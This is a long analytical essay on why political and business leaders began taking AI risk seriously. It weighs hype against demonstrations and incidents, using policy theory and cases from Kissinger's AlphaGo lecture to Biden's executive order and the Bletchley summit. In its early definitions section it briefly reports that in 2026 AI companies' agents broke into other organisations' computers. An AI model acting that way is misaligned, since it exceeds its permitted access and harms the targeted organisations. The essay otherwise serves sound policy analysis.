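# What has moved government and business leaders to take AI risk seriously: hype, demonstrated capability or incidents

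## What would show that a leader's view of AI risk has changed

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence systems will cause serious harm, from cyberattacks and other misuse to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. Since 2016, and far more often since 2023, heads of government, ministers, central bankers and chief executives have at times begun to take that risk seriously, and at other times have stopped doing so.

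People disagree about why leaders have come to take AI risk seriously. One explanation is that they saw an AI system do something they had thought out of reach, or saw one cause real trouble. Another is that they responded to marketing and alarm, much of it from companies that benefit from a reputation for building something formidable. If capability moved leaders, better tests should persuade more of them, and their concern should last as long as the capability does. If publicity moved them, their concern will probably fade when the publicity does, and in the meantime governments may be basing rules on marketing claims. Both explanations could also be true, of different leaders or of one leader in different years.

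### Hype, demonstration and incident

Hype means claims, whether promises or warnings, about what AI can or will do that go beyond the evidence that can be checked. One such promise is what the writer Cory Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* explains that he means Mark Zuckerberg's repeated, overblown claim to investors that Meta is developing technology with an amazing power to make people buy things.

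A demonstration shows what an AI system can do, live or through published tests, before it has caused harm. One example is the published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the company Anthropic. An incident is an event outside a test in which an AI system, or someone using one, caused harm or crossed a limit. In 2026, for instance, AI companies' own agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line) broke into other organisations' computers. A test becomes an incident as soon as it reaches somebody else's network.

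A claim can be both true and hype. Suppose a company announces that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, but publishes no results and lets no outsider test the model. Even if the model can do it, the claim is hype at that point because nobody outside the company can check it. If a government laboratory confirms the claim six months later, the claim was true all along but now has evidence behind it. A sound result can also become hype if someone exaggerates it before it reaches a minister. For example, a model that completes a simulated attack on an undefended network has shown a real capability. A briefing that describes this as the power to black out a city claims more than the test showed.

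The date a leader's view changed helps show what changed it. If a minister believed an unchecked claim in March and testers confirmed it in September, she was right, but demonstrated capability was not what persuaded her.

### Signs of belief, from weakest to strongest

Observers can only infer a leader's beliefs from outward signs, some of which are much easier to fake than others. From roughly weakest to strongest, these signs are public statements, reported private remarks, a leader's own account of what changed their mind, repeated surveys, actions that require sacrifice, and binding rules.

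A public statement has a date and exact wording, so it can establish that a position changed and when. It is poor evidence of belief, because the speaker gives up almost nothing by making it and someone chose the words for an audience. Risk disclosures by the large American companies in the S&P 500 share index are similarly weak evidence, despite their legal form. Leaving out a risk can bring a lawsuit, while including one has little downside, so a careful lawyer will list AI whether or not the directors worry about it.

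Private remarks are less staged than public ones, but they reach the public through people with their own motives, such as an aide or a lobbyist who wants a meeting to look like a success. An account is much more credible if it comes from two witnesses who don't share an interest than if it comes from only one.

A leader's own account of a change of mind is the only item on the list that gives a cause. That cause may be wrong, because people simplify events when they remember them, and an afternoon watching an impressive AI demonstration makes a better story than a year and a half of memos.

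Surveys that ask the same question in the same words before and after an event count people whose views stayed the same as well as those whose views changed, so the result doesn't depend on who talks to the press. But powerful people seldom answer surveys, and the second round may reach different people from the first. Most such surveys also lack a control group of comparable people whom the event didn't affect, so a rise in concern could be due to something else that happened in the same months.

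A costly action is one that loses a leader money, time or allies. A chief executive who was only pretending to take AI risk seriously would be reluctant to hold back a finished product. But a company can also announce a pause in work on a product that wasn't ready anyway, so one has to ask whether the loss was real.

Binding rules come last because they constrain people who have since lost interest, including the leader's successors, and because passing them requires the support of many people. They are weaker evidence of one person's views than their place in the order suggests, since legislators vote for bills for all sorts of reasons and a president may sign one that he could not have stopped. The order reflects degree of commitment rather than strength of evidence about belief. The leader's own account is weak evidence of what caused a change, but it may be the only direct evidence there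 is.

### Five questions for every case

1. What did the leader see or hear, and who had checked it?
2. What did the leader hold before?
3. What did the leader say and do afterwards?
4. What else could explain the change?
5. What policy followed, and did it last?

Observers can easily overlook whether a leader was already worried about AI risk before seeing a demonstration. If so, the demonstration cannot have converted them, though it may have given them a reason to speak up or a better argument to use on colleagues.

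The fourth takes the most work because there are many rival explanations and they overlap. A company may have a commercial interest in the change. An election may be near, and voters may have become nervous about AI before the candidate did. Lobbyists may have supplied both the concern and the draft bill. Rivalry with China may lead one leader to back controls that keep the technology from Beijing, and another to oppose them for fear of falling behind. Officials may also have drafted a measure before the event that supposedly inspired it, in which case the event at most gave them an occasion to introduce it. The same explanations can apply when leaders stop worrying. A minister may drop the subject because the government has changed, rather than because of reassuring evidence about AI.

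The fifth question is about policy uptake, meaning whether concern leads to a decision such as a budget, an office, a voluntary agreement or a binding rule. Concern often doesn't get that far. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates the question of why some issues get onto the agenda from the question of why some policy options then become policy. A leader's change of mind is relevant mainly to how issues get onto the agenda.

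### Windows, cycles and disasters

Political scientists were working on both puzzles long before AI. According to the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, John Kingdon noticed a pattern in how topics reached policymakers while studying American health and transport policy in the 1970s and 1980s. He described it in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarizes it as three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, issues compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, people inside and outside government develop ideas and solutions. The political stream includes everything else that affects which issues get attention, such as the national mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, giving a brief chance to join the three. "Policy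 entrepreneurs" join them by spending time, energy and resources on tying their preferred solution to a problem already under discussion.

Kingdon thought a policy answer usually has to exist before officials notice the problem, because their attention moves to another problem before anyone can design one from scratch. This is surprising, since one might expect them to design an answer after noticing the problem. Most policy windows close before officials do anything.

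This suggests that AI policy adopted after a demonstration or an incident should resemble a proposal someone had already prepared. The same shock should produce a law in one country and nothing in another, depending on which proposals were ready and who was in office. Policy can also change without any leader changing their mind, if a leader who was already worried gets the chance to act. Kingdon also found that policymakers' personal experiences and powerful symbols mostly reinforced concerns they already had. That counts against accounts in which one astonishing demonstration changes a president's mind, though it doesn't rule them out.

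Kingdon's framework fits almost anything in hindsight. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, but only 334 applied, tested or examined it, according to their abstracts. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that the framework's users use the same terms but define them differently. If researchers infer that a window was open or shut only from whether a policy succeeded, the window can't explain that outcome. Applying the framework to AI requires evidence that the draft and its sponsor were both there before the event.

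Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, wrote about the American public rather than its leaders. He argued that attention to a domestic problem rises and falls in a regular cycle that has little to do with how bad the problem is. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints the passage in which he describes the cycle's five stages. In the first, the problem alarms a few experts but not the public. Then a dramatic series of events, or something else, brings sudden public alarm and euphoric confidence that society can soon fix the problem. Next, people learn what a fix would require, including sacrifices by groups that benefit from the present arrangements. Interest then fades as people get discouraged, threatened or bored, and by then another issue has usually arrived. In the last stage, the problem stays in limbo, with occasional revivals of interest. It still gets more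 attention than it did before the cycle began, because the bodies that governments founded during the alarm nearly always survive. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was created during the War on Poverty and still existed after the public had moved on.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested part of Downs's theory on American government organisations and found that their activity peaked at the height of public concern or just after it. Other critics have faulted Downs for proposing too many stages and for missing how new institutions can keep attention alive.

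If AI follows the cycle, there would probably be a burst of summits and new institutes at first, along with confidence that these would take care of the problem. It would then become clear that real restraint slows growth or loses ground to rivals, and discussion of the risk would die down. AI systems could keep improving throughout, and the new institutes would probably still exist after leaders had stopped giving speeches about the risk.

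AI may not follow Downs's cycle. He thought it applied to problems that hurt only a minority (usually under 15 per cent of the population), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. AI seems to fit the first two conditions so far, but it fits the third badly because each new model is news. A deeper mismatch is that Downs had in mind problems like poverty and racism, which he thought had usually been far worse before the public noticed them. But the abilities that worry people about AI have grown since the public noticed.

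Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. These are focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that push a problem onto the agenda of decision-makers. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that such events are rare and harmful, and that they can reveal future harms as well as present ones. Their effects on policy differ. According to Birkland, outrage over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to less change, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised. Birkland's later article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an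 issue after such an event.

On this view, incidents should move policy more than demonstrations do, because demonstrations have no victims. But an AI incident may resemble Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez. When an agent breaks into a company's servers, there is no visible damage to film, as there was when oil covered the beaches, and the harm may mean little to people outside the industry. The company responsible will probably also describe the event as narrowly as it can, while campaigners describe it as broadly as they can. A leader who hears about an incident usually hears one of those versions.

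### Warnings as advertising

Kingdon, Downs and Birkland mostly assume that the problem is real. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, starts from the suspicion that it may be a sales claim. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), he accepts that most of the growing literature on technology's problems is a good thing, but objects to a part he calls "criti-hype", which repeats sellers' claims about a product as warnings. For example, a critic might warn that a product can control minds because its seller boasts that it can, when neither has checked.

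Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel as its guest, applies the idea to AI. Its introduction says that social media, biogenetics and AI could ruin us all, or at least "that’s what people tell you when they’re selling something". The argument is that a machine that might end the world must be very powerful, and investors and customers want powerful machines. A second version is that a large company can gain from regulation it appears to invite, because it can easily afford licences, audits and security teams that might put a newcomer out of business. Talk of distant catastrophe may also draw attention away from harms that the company's products are causing now.

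Vinsel made a related complaint about his own colleagues in 2024. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he wrote that critical researchers tend to study the latest hyped technologies, which few people use yet, rather than the ones that already do damage. That criticism applies less to AI as it comes into general use and incidents accumulate.

If criti-hype explains leaders' concern, we would expect them to become more concerned when AI companies announce products, and to describe the risks in the companies' own phrases. Independent tests would do little to raise or lower their concern. We would also expect them to favor remedies that benefit those companies, such as large public contracts or rules that only the biggest firms can afford to follow.

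There are good objections to the theory that AI companies' warnings are advertising. A motive for making a claim does not make the claim false. Smoke alarm makers have every reason to talk about house fires, which are a real danger. Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them, since they can frighten customers and give regulators and plaintiffs something to quote. And the theory does little to explain why people with nothing to sell give the same warning.

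A company's actions after it issues a warning are better evidence of its leaders' views than the warning itself. If it lets outside testers examine the model and publish what they find, it takes a risk that a company that only wanted publicity would avoid. Withholding the model from the public is more ambiguous evidence, because it loses revenue but the scarcity also attracts publicity.

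## AlphaGo and GPT-4: leaders who named the demonstration that changed their minds

Few leaders explain in any detail what changed their minds about AI, but Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, traced his concern to a lecture about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote about watching an OpenAI model sit a biology exam. The testimony from China is second-hand and comes from two government advisers, who told a reporter that AlphaGo had made a deep impression on the country's politicians.

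### Kissinger's lecture

Kissinger (2018) describes a conference on transatlantic issues three years earlier in his Atlantic essay *How the Enlightenment Ends*. He was about to skip the session on AI because it was outside his usual concerns, but the start of the talk made him stay. The speaker described a program that would soon challenge the world's best Go players. He said that nobody could have programmed this ability in advance and that the machine had learned by playing against itself. Within months the program, AlphaGo, was beating champions.

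Kissinger heard a developer describe what "his machine" could do and was about to do, but didn't see it do anything. The claim was correct, and by 2018 anyone could look up the games, but when he heard it he was apparently taking the developer's word for it.

Kissinger's main worry about AI seems to have been an unusual one, that AI might reach correct answers nobody could explain, leaving people unable to make sense of their own world. He also feared that people would change how they think to suit the machines. He thought AI was more likely to misread its instructions than to turn on its creators, though he did ask whether small errors might build up into catastrophic ones. He still expected great benefits for medicine and clean energy.

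After the lecture he organised informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities, which he wrote had increased his concerns. The essay came after three years of conversation, so the lecture was not its only cause. In TIME's *Henry Kissinger’s Last Crusade*, an interview from 2021, he recalled small seminars every three or four weeks with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Later, he said, the two of them met the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher every Sunday afternoon for a year to write a book, *The Age of AI*. He was in his nineties, and the time he gave to the subject suggests that he cared about it.

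Kissinger remained interested in AI, but his conclusions about it were less settled. In 2019 he doubted that arms control could work for AI, because countries can count missiles but can't easily see each other's software. MIT Technology Review reported those doubts and called him "something of an AI naysayer". Yet *The Metamorphosis*, a follow-up article he wrote with two co-authors (opening available on Magzter), called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and argued against trying to halt it. Fortune (2023) reported that by May 2023 he was calling on governments to account for AI's hazards. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, he and Allison then looked to the nuclear age for lessons.

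Kissinger held no office, so any policy had to come through other people. His essay asked the US government to consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. The nearest equivalent was probably the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a congressional body that Schmidt led. Schmidt said in 2021 that roughly half of its recommendations had gone into the annual defence law. But the commission focused largely on keeping ahead of China rather than on Kissinger's worries about the human mind, and it's unclear whether his essay influenced it.

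### Which year, and who was at the door

Kissinger told the story several times, and accounts differ on the year of the lecture. TIME places it at the 2016 meeting of Bilderberg, a private annual conference of European and North American politicians, executives and academics. *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, on a talk he gave there, also gives 2016. But Wladawsky-Berger (2019), blogging about the same talk, reports that Kissinger said 2015, so the discrepancy may come from the reporters.

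The evidence favours 2015. Artificial intelligence was on the Bilderberg agenda that June, according to DW's *Ripe for conspiracy theorists?* (2015), whereas the 2016 list in Transcend Media Service's *The List — Bilderberg 2016* (2016) has only "technological innovation". AlphaGo had also beaten the South Korean master Lee Se-dol in March 2016, so a speaker that June is unlikely to have said that the program would soon challenge champions.

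The year matters because a forecast persuaded him in 2015, before the famous result was known in 2016.

The speaker may have been Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the Google-owned company that built AlphaGo. He and Kissinger both appear on the 2015 participant list that Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten (2015) published. Hassabis is therefore the obvious candidate, but Kissinger names nobody, so this is unconfirmed. Kissinger may have felt unable to name the speaker, because Bilderberg participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it (Bilderberg Meetings, 2016).

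A more important omission from the 2018 essay is Schmidt's role. In the essay, Kissinger stays in the room because of the talk itself. In December 2021, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, he said that he had been trying to avoid the AlphaGo talk, and that Schmidt stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. Both versions can be true if Schmidt got him into the seat and the speaker kept him there. But the essay omits that a senior figure at the company that owned AlphaGo had steered him towards a talk about it. The 2021 version isn't disinterested either, because the two men were by then promoting a book together, and a story about how they came to work on it suited the occasion.

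Kissinger was also worried about Google before he knew anything about AI. Schmidt had invited him to speak there, and Kissinger had called the company a threat to civilisation because he thought it was dangerous for one firm to control what information people saw and tailor it to what they found plausible. "That's how I got into it," he told TIME. Schmidt agreed that the visit to Google "got him thinking". This seems to have happened before the lecture. If so, AlphaGo was a new and better example of something that already bothered him, much as Kingdon would have expected.

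Even the game in his account changed over the years. The essay describes a lecture about Go and separately mentions AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess in a few hours. At MIT in 2019, as The Tech noted, he credited AlphaGo with a new style of chess. In 2021 he spoke of a "Deep Think computer" that had learned chess in four hours. He had evidently merged things he had learned at different times, and he probably could no longer separate what he felt in the room from what he concluded later. None of this suggests that he invented the lecture.

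### AlphaGo in Beijing

AlphaGo's matches were much better evidence than a lecture. The opponents were among the best players in the world, and the games were public, so nobody had to trust Google about who had won. The program beat Lee in 2016, and in May 2017 Google brought it to China, where it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan set targets through 2030, as DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) explains, and aimed for China to lead the world in AI by then.

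The claim that the matches inspired the plan comes from a New York Times story that month, which GotchaMobi reposted as *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*. Two professors who had advised the government on AI said Lee's defeat had profoundly affected politicians in China. The Times called this one of the greatest spurs to the plan and compared it to Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a burst of spending on science.

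The Times didn't name the professors, as Quartz pointed out, and no politician confirmed what they said. Others repeated the story with growing certainty. An August article on the website of CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, described the games as "galvanizing" politicians to invest and the two professors as helping to shape the plan. The Council on Foreign Relations later stated as fact that the 2016 match was China's Sputnik moment. Johnson (2018) used the same phrase for the 2017 match in *China and the US are Racing to Develop AI Weapons*. The venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee used it too, in a passage that TVO published, but he was describing entrepreneurs in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, and their reaction is weak evidence of how the State Council reacted.

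The 2017 match was not the origin of the policy. According to MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, a report from the Ke Jie event, China had already added AI to its national innovation strategy earlier that year and pledged about $15 billion for the industry by 2018. The two months between the match and the national plan would also have been very little time to write one from nothing.

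The 2016 match remains a plausible cause, because it came before all of this. A draft or budget from before March 2016 would considerably weaken the advisers' account, and one from the weeks afterwards would support it. Without either, it's hard to separate the match's effect from China's long habit of using industrial policy to catch up with richer countries. Chinese AI researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Their professional association was pushing for AI courses to have a higher academic status, and a humiliating defeat at a game the Chinese have played for thousands of years would help anyone asking for funding. In Kingdon's terms, the match may have opened a policy window for people who already had proposals in mind.

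Live video coverage of Ke Jie's match disappeared in China at the last minute, presumably on official orders, which is a small sign that the authorities took the games seriously. They may have feared a national embarrassment, or simply not wanted to give Google the publicity.

### Gates's biology exam

Unlike Kissinger and the Chinese politicians, Gates chose the test himself. In 2022 he challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American secondary-school pupils take for college credit, without being trained to answer the exam's questions. He picked biology because he thought the exam required critical thinking as well as recall. According to GeekWire, he expected the task to take OpenAI two or three years, but the company finished in a few months.

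The model got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right and then answered six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave it a 5, the highest grade. Gates and the others in the room then asked it what to say to a father with a sick child. Gates wrote in *The Age of AI has Begun* (March 2023), in an extract reproduced by OODA Loop, that its reply was probably better than most of them would have managed, and he called the experience "stunning". He writes in the essay that only one other demonstration had ever struck him as revolutionary, which was his first sight of a graphical user interface in 1980. Microsoft later made its fortune from the windows and icons of that kind of interface.

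Setting the bar in advance is good practice because it prevents a company from showing only what its product does well. But Gates is the only source for nearly all of this, including his forecast of two or three years, which he reported after he knew the result. He doesn't name the expert. OpenAI prepared the model, and only OpenAI could have known how many similar biology questions were in its training data. Old exams and revision guides are widely available online, so the training data could include many such questions even if nobody trained the model for the test. Microsoft had also invested heavily in OpenAI, which gave Gates, as Microsoft's co-founder, a reason to be pleased.

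The exam changed Gates's view less than the word "revolutionary" suggests. He had given the company two or three years to do it, so he already believed it could be done, and was surprised by the speed. Prakash (2023) observed in *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’* that Gates was already well known as an optimist about AI. Gates said the exam inspired him to think about what AI could achieve in the next five to ten years. His essay also discussed risks, including that AI could worsen inequity instead of reducing it. He published it about four months after the public release of ChatGPT, when many people were writing about AI, so the exam may explain his enthusiasm better than the essay's timing.

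His tone has darkened since. Education Week's *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education* (2026) reports a post of nearly 6,000 words in which he predicted "one of the most turbulent times in human history" and warned that many people might end up learning less. The 2022 exam can't explain much of that change, because he was mostly delighted by it earlier.

### Danger or prize

AlphaGo made Kissinger worry about the future of human reason. If the two professors were right, it made Chinese politicians want to own the technology. Nobody disputed the capability, so the difference must lie in their earlier experiences and concerns. Kissinger had spent his life on the meaning of history and already distrusted Google. The Chinese government had spent decades trying to catch up with the West, and it feared falling behind rather than harm from the AI systems themselves. Gates had made a fortune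 from the last demonstration that astonished him, and he saw GPT-4 mostly as another opportunity.

A demonstration can thus convince a leader that AI matters without settling whether to restrain it or buy more of it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes better tests of AI systems will make governments more careful, because a convincing test may well do the opposite, particularly if the system belongs to a rival. China's reaction was the only one of the three with a large budget attached, which makes it the strongest evidence of belief by the standard of costly action, although the evidence for what caused it is the weakest.

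### Stories people tell afterwards

Kissinger wrote about the lecture he heard three years later, and Gates wrote about GPT-4's exam the year after it. Both knew by then that AI had become important, and having noticed early was flattering. Kissinger's account was sincere but left out a lot, which we know only because he told the story to several audiences. Gates's account may have similar gaps.

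It would help to hear from people who saw the same thing and weren't persuaded. About 140 people were due at the 2015 Bilderberg meeting, including a former French prime minister and the chief executives of Siemens and Lazard. Some of them presumably sat through the same session on AI without changing their minds. They had no reason to write an essay about it, so a collection of conversion stories will always make demonstrations look more persuasive than they are.

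The developers were also involved in all three cases. Google's Schmidt urged Kissinger to attend the lecture, Google took AlphaGo to China, and OpenAI prepared the model that took Gates's exam. The results can still be accurate, and the Go matches in particular were about as open to checking as a demonstration can be. But a company decides when to show a system and to whom, and it is unlikely to show leaders the system's failures.

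## ChatGPT and the governments of 2023

Kissinger heard about AlphaGo at a private conference, and Gates watched GPT-4 take its exam months before the public could use it. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and anyone with a browser, including ministers, could soon find out what it did well and some of what it did badly. Within a year, President Joe Biden had signed a long executive order on AI, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had brought 28 countries together for a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

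ChatGPT was one of several influences on the two governments. Aides gave demonstrations, scientists and executives signed public warnings, newspapers covered AI constantly, and companies and their critics lobbied. Nobody can say exactly how much each mattered, but the dates rule out some causal claims.

### What Biden saw, and what he signed

Biden's first session with ChatGPT was fairly light-hearted, according to his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, who described it to Wired in an account Quartz retold. It probably took place in late March 2023 or soon after, because Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen a national medal at a ceremony on 21 March. Springsteen comes from New Jersey, so Biden asked about a lawsuit between that state and his own, Delaware. He and Prabhakar had ChatGPT explain the case as if to a six-year-old and then write a Supreme Court brief. An image generator also produced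 a picture of his dog behind the Oval Office desk. Prabhakar recalled him saying, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that."

This was a weak test of the technology. Prabhakar recalled that the brief looked like formal legal analysis, but it could still have gotten the law wrong. In June a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

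The public steps followed quickly. *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'* (Miller, 2023) reports that Biden met his science and technology advisers in early April and held the companies selling AI responsible for those risks. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Biden briefly joined them. Within a week, the White House was working with hackers to try to break through ChatGPT's safeguards, according to a headline on Fortune's *Matt O'Brien* page. On 20 June, Biden told participants at an AI meeting in San Francisco, "I have a lot to learn", according to the transcript at The American Presidency Project.

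On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models for security before release, with outside experts taking part, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. President Biden issued his executive order on AI on 30 October.

The fullest account of what had moved Biden is an Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) carried that day. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, read bad AI poetry, and heard software turn three seconds of a voice into a whole fake conversation. *Biden's legacy on AI policy* (Shivaram, 2024) includes a recording in which Biden tells the voice story himself and says he had watched a fake of himself.

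He was therefore worried mostly about fraud and deception, such as a scammer calling an older person and sounding like a relative. According to Fortune, the fake images and voices led him to make labelling and watermarking a priority, and the order required the Commerce Department to write guidance on both. This is probably the clearest link in 2023 between a demonstration and a specific policy.

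The order's toughest provision has no such link. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to require leading AI developers to give the government their safety test results. A cloned voice is a good reason for watermarks, but it is little evidence of whether a future model could help someone build a weapon. That provision more likely came from advisers, outside experts and the July talks with companies.

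Biden had also believed since before ChatGPT that the government had been too slow to deal with social media and that young people were suffering for it. In San Francisco, SHOOTonline reported, he repeated that social media had shown the harm technology can do "without the right safeguards in place." His administration had published principles for AI, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in early October 2022, about eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. So the concern and some of the proposals already existed, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

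Biden watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Reed joked that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. The film at most added to a concern Biden already had, since it opened in July, after months of meetings, though a popular story gives it some of the credit.

Everyone who described Biden's change of mind worked for him. Reed and Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, spoke as the White House announced the order, when it was good publicity to present the president as curious and energetic, especially since his age was already an election issue. Zients quoted him as saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace." The time Biden spent on AI is better evidence than these accounts. His cabinet discussed it at two meetings, and the last review of the order ran for 70 minutes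 instead of 30, in the same week as a mass shooting in Maine and during the war between Israel and Hamas.

### Sunak, the laboratories and Bletchley

Sunak was at first enthusiastic about AI. UKTN (2023) noted that he had earlier set out a vision for speeding up the British AI sector, and his government's white paper of March 2023 left AI to existing regulators instead of proposing a new law. In April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team to work on large general-purpose models.

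On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Fox Business, *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together*). Their joint statement, published as the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This range is much wider than Biden's fake phone calls, and the language was unusual for a head of government. The statement mentions no demonstration, so Sunak may have relied mainly on what the three men and his own advisers told him.

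Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company. The UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records a conversation about growth and Britain's ambition to be a "science and technology superpower". Sunak evidently saw no conflict between the two meetings, and safety may have appealed to him partly as a field Britain could lead.

On 7 June, during a visit to Washington, he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. On 26 October he announced an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce and would examine new models. In the same speech he said that Britain wouldn't rush to regulate.

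At the summit on 1 and 2 November, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, either deliberate or accidental. A smaller group of governments, which didn't include China, also agreed with several leading companies that governments should help test models before release.

Sunak had clearly changed his view of the risk, or at least what he was prepared to say about it, and had put public money and much of his own time into the issue. But he had hardly changed his view of regulation, and at the end of the year he still had no AI bill.

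### Two warnings and their timing

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on laboratories to pause training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Thousands of people signed the letter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company that year.

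The letter failed as a proposal, since no laboratory paused and neither Biden nor Sunak asked one to. It may still have helped to get AI onto the agenda, because it gave journalists a dispute to report and officials a reason to ask for a briefing. Biden met his science advisers about two weeks after the letter, but he also tried ChatGPT in those same few weeks, and he may well have done so without hearing of the letter.

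The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the second warning, a single sentence, on 30 May. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* lists Altman, senior people from Google and Microsoft, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories.

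This sentence came too late to explain some of that summer's alarm. Harris had met the company heads almost four weeks before, and Sunak's joint statement had used the phrase "existential threats" six days before. The sentence may have encouraged Sunak to announce his summit eight days later, although prime ministers usually spend longer than that preparing such an announcement. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whom Sunak had already heard from in person.

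Press coverage and public opinion are harder to date. ChatGPT generated much of the coverage, which led more people to try ChatGPT. Members of Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to figures cited in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). By the summer of 2023, a president who did nothing about AI would have looked slow, regardless of his private beliefs.

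### Did the companies write the agenda?

A sceptic can make a good case that they did. In May 2023 the same few firms had access to both the British and US governments. Sunak issued his statement jointly with the people he might have to regulate, and it proposed remedies they could accept: safety measures, "voluntary actions that labs are considering", and international collaboration. The companies also agreed to work closely with a taskforce that had £100 million of public money. Altman told the US Senate that month that the government should license the most powerful models, a scheme that OpenAI could afford and a small competitor probably couldn't.

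Signing the extinction sentence committed nobody to anything, and the companies went on training larger models. The claim that AI might wipe out humanity was hype by the definition used here, since no test available in 2023 could show it. It also made the companies' products sound powerful. If Vinsel's theory of criti-hype is right, we would expect a government document to repeat the sellers' most dramatic phrase. Meanwhile, automated systems were already leaving people worse off. Fortune quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden official who had helped write AI principles, on the problems with law enforcement's use of facial recognition and other AI tools.

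But the theory doesn't fit Washington well. By his aides' account, Biden was alarmed mainly by fraud and fakes. The examples he saw also included bad poetry, which executives would hardly have chosen to make AI look fearsome. He heard from the companies' critics as well. The American Civil Liberties Union met White House officials, labour and civil rights groups pressed the administration hard, and Biden told campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. His order covered civil rights, privacy and workers' rights, and it made part of the companies' voluntary July commitments compulsory. If the industry had controlled the process, it would probably have stopped at the voluntary commitments.

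Some of those who warned about AI had little to gain from doing so. Hinton, who had just left Google, told CNN that he had "suddenly realized that these things are getting smarter than us". He had no test to support this and could have been wrong, but he probably wasn't saying it to sell software.

Industry influence therefore seems to explain Britain's response better than that of the United States, and the choice of remedies better than the concern about AI risk. Sunak wanted to attract AI companies, which gave him a reason to prefer voluntary measures even if he fully believed the warnings about existential threats.

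### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Accounts from inside the White House cover one man, but Hatz and colleagues surveyed local elected officials across the United States before and after ChatGPT's release. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials, drew random samples from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 (the paper gives the dates as April–May in one place and May–June in another) and 504 in May and June 2023.

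Officials answered the same substantive questions in both rounds. They said how they expected AI to affect their community and the wider world between 2025 and 2050, from jobs and mental health to surveillance and great power war, whether they thought the government should regulate AI, and whether particular federal policies would benefit the country. Other questions covered AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100, the chance that their own government would soon have to make decisions about AI, and whether they felt informed enough to make them.

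| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
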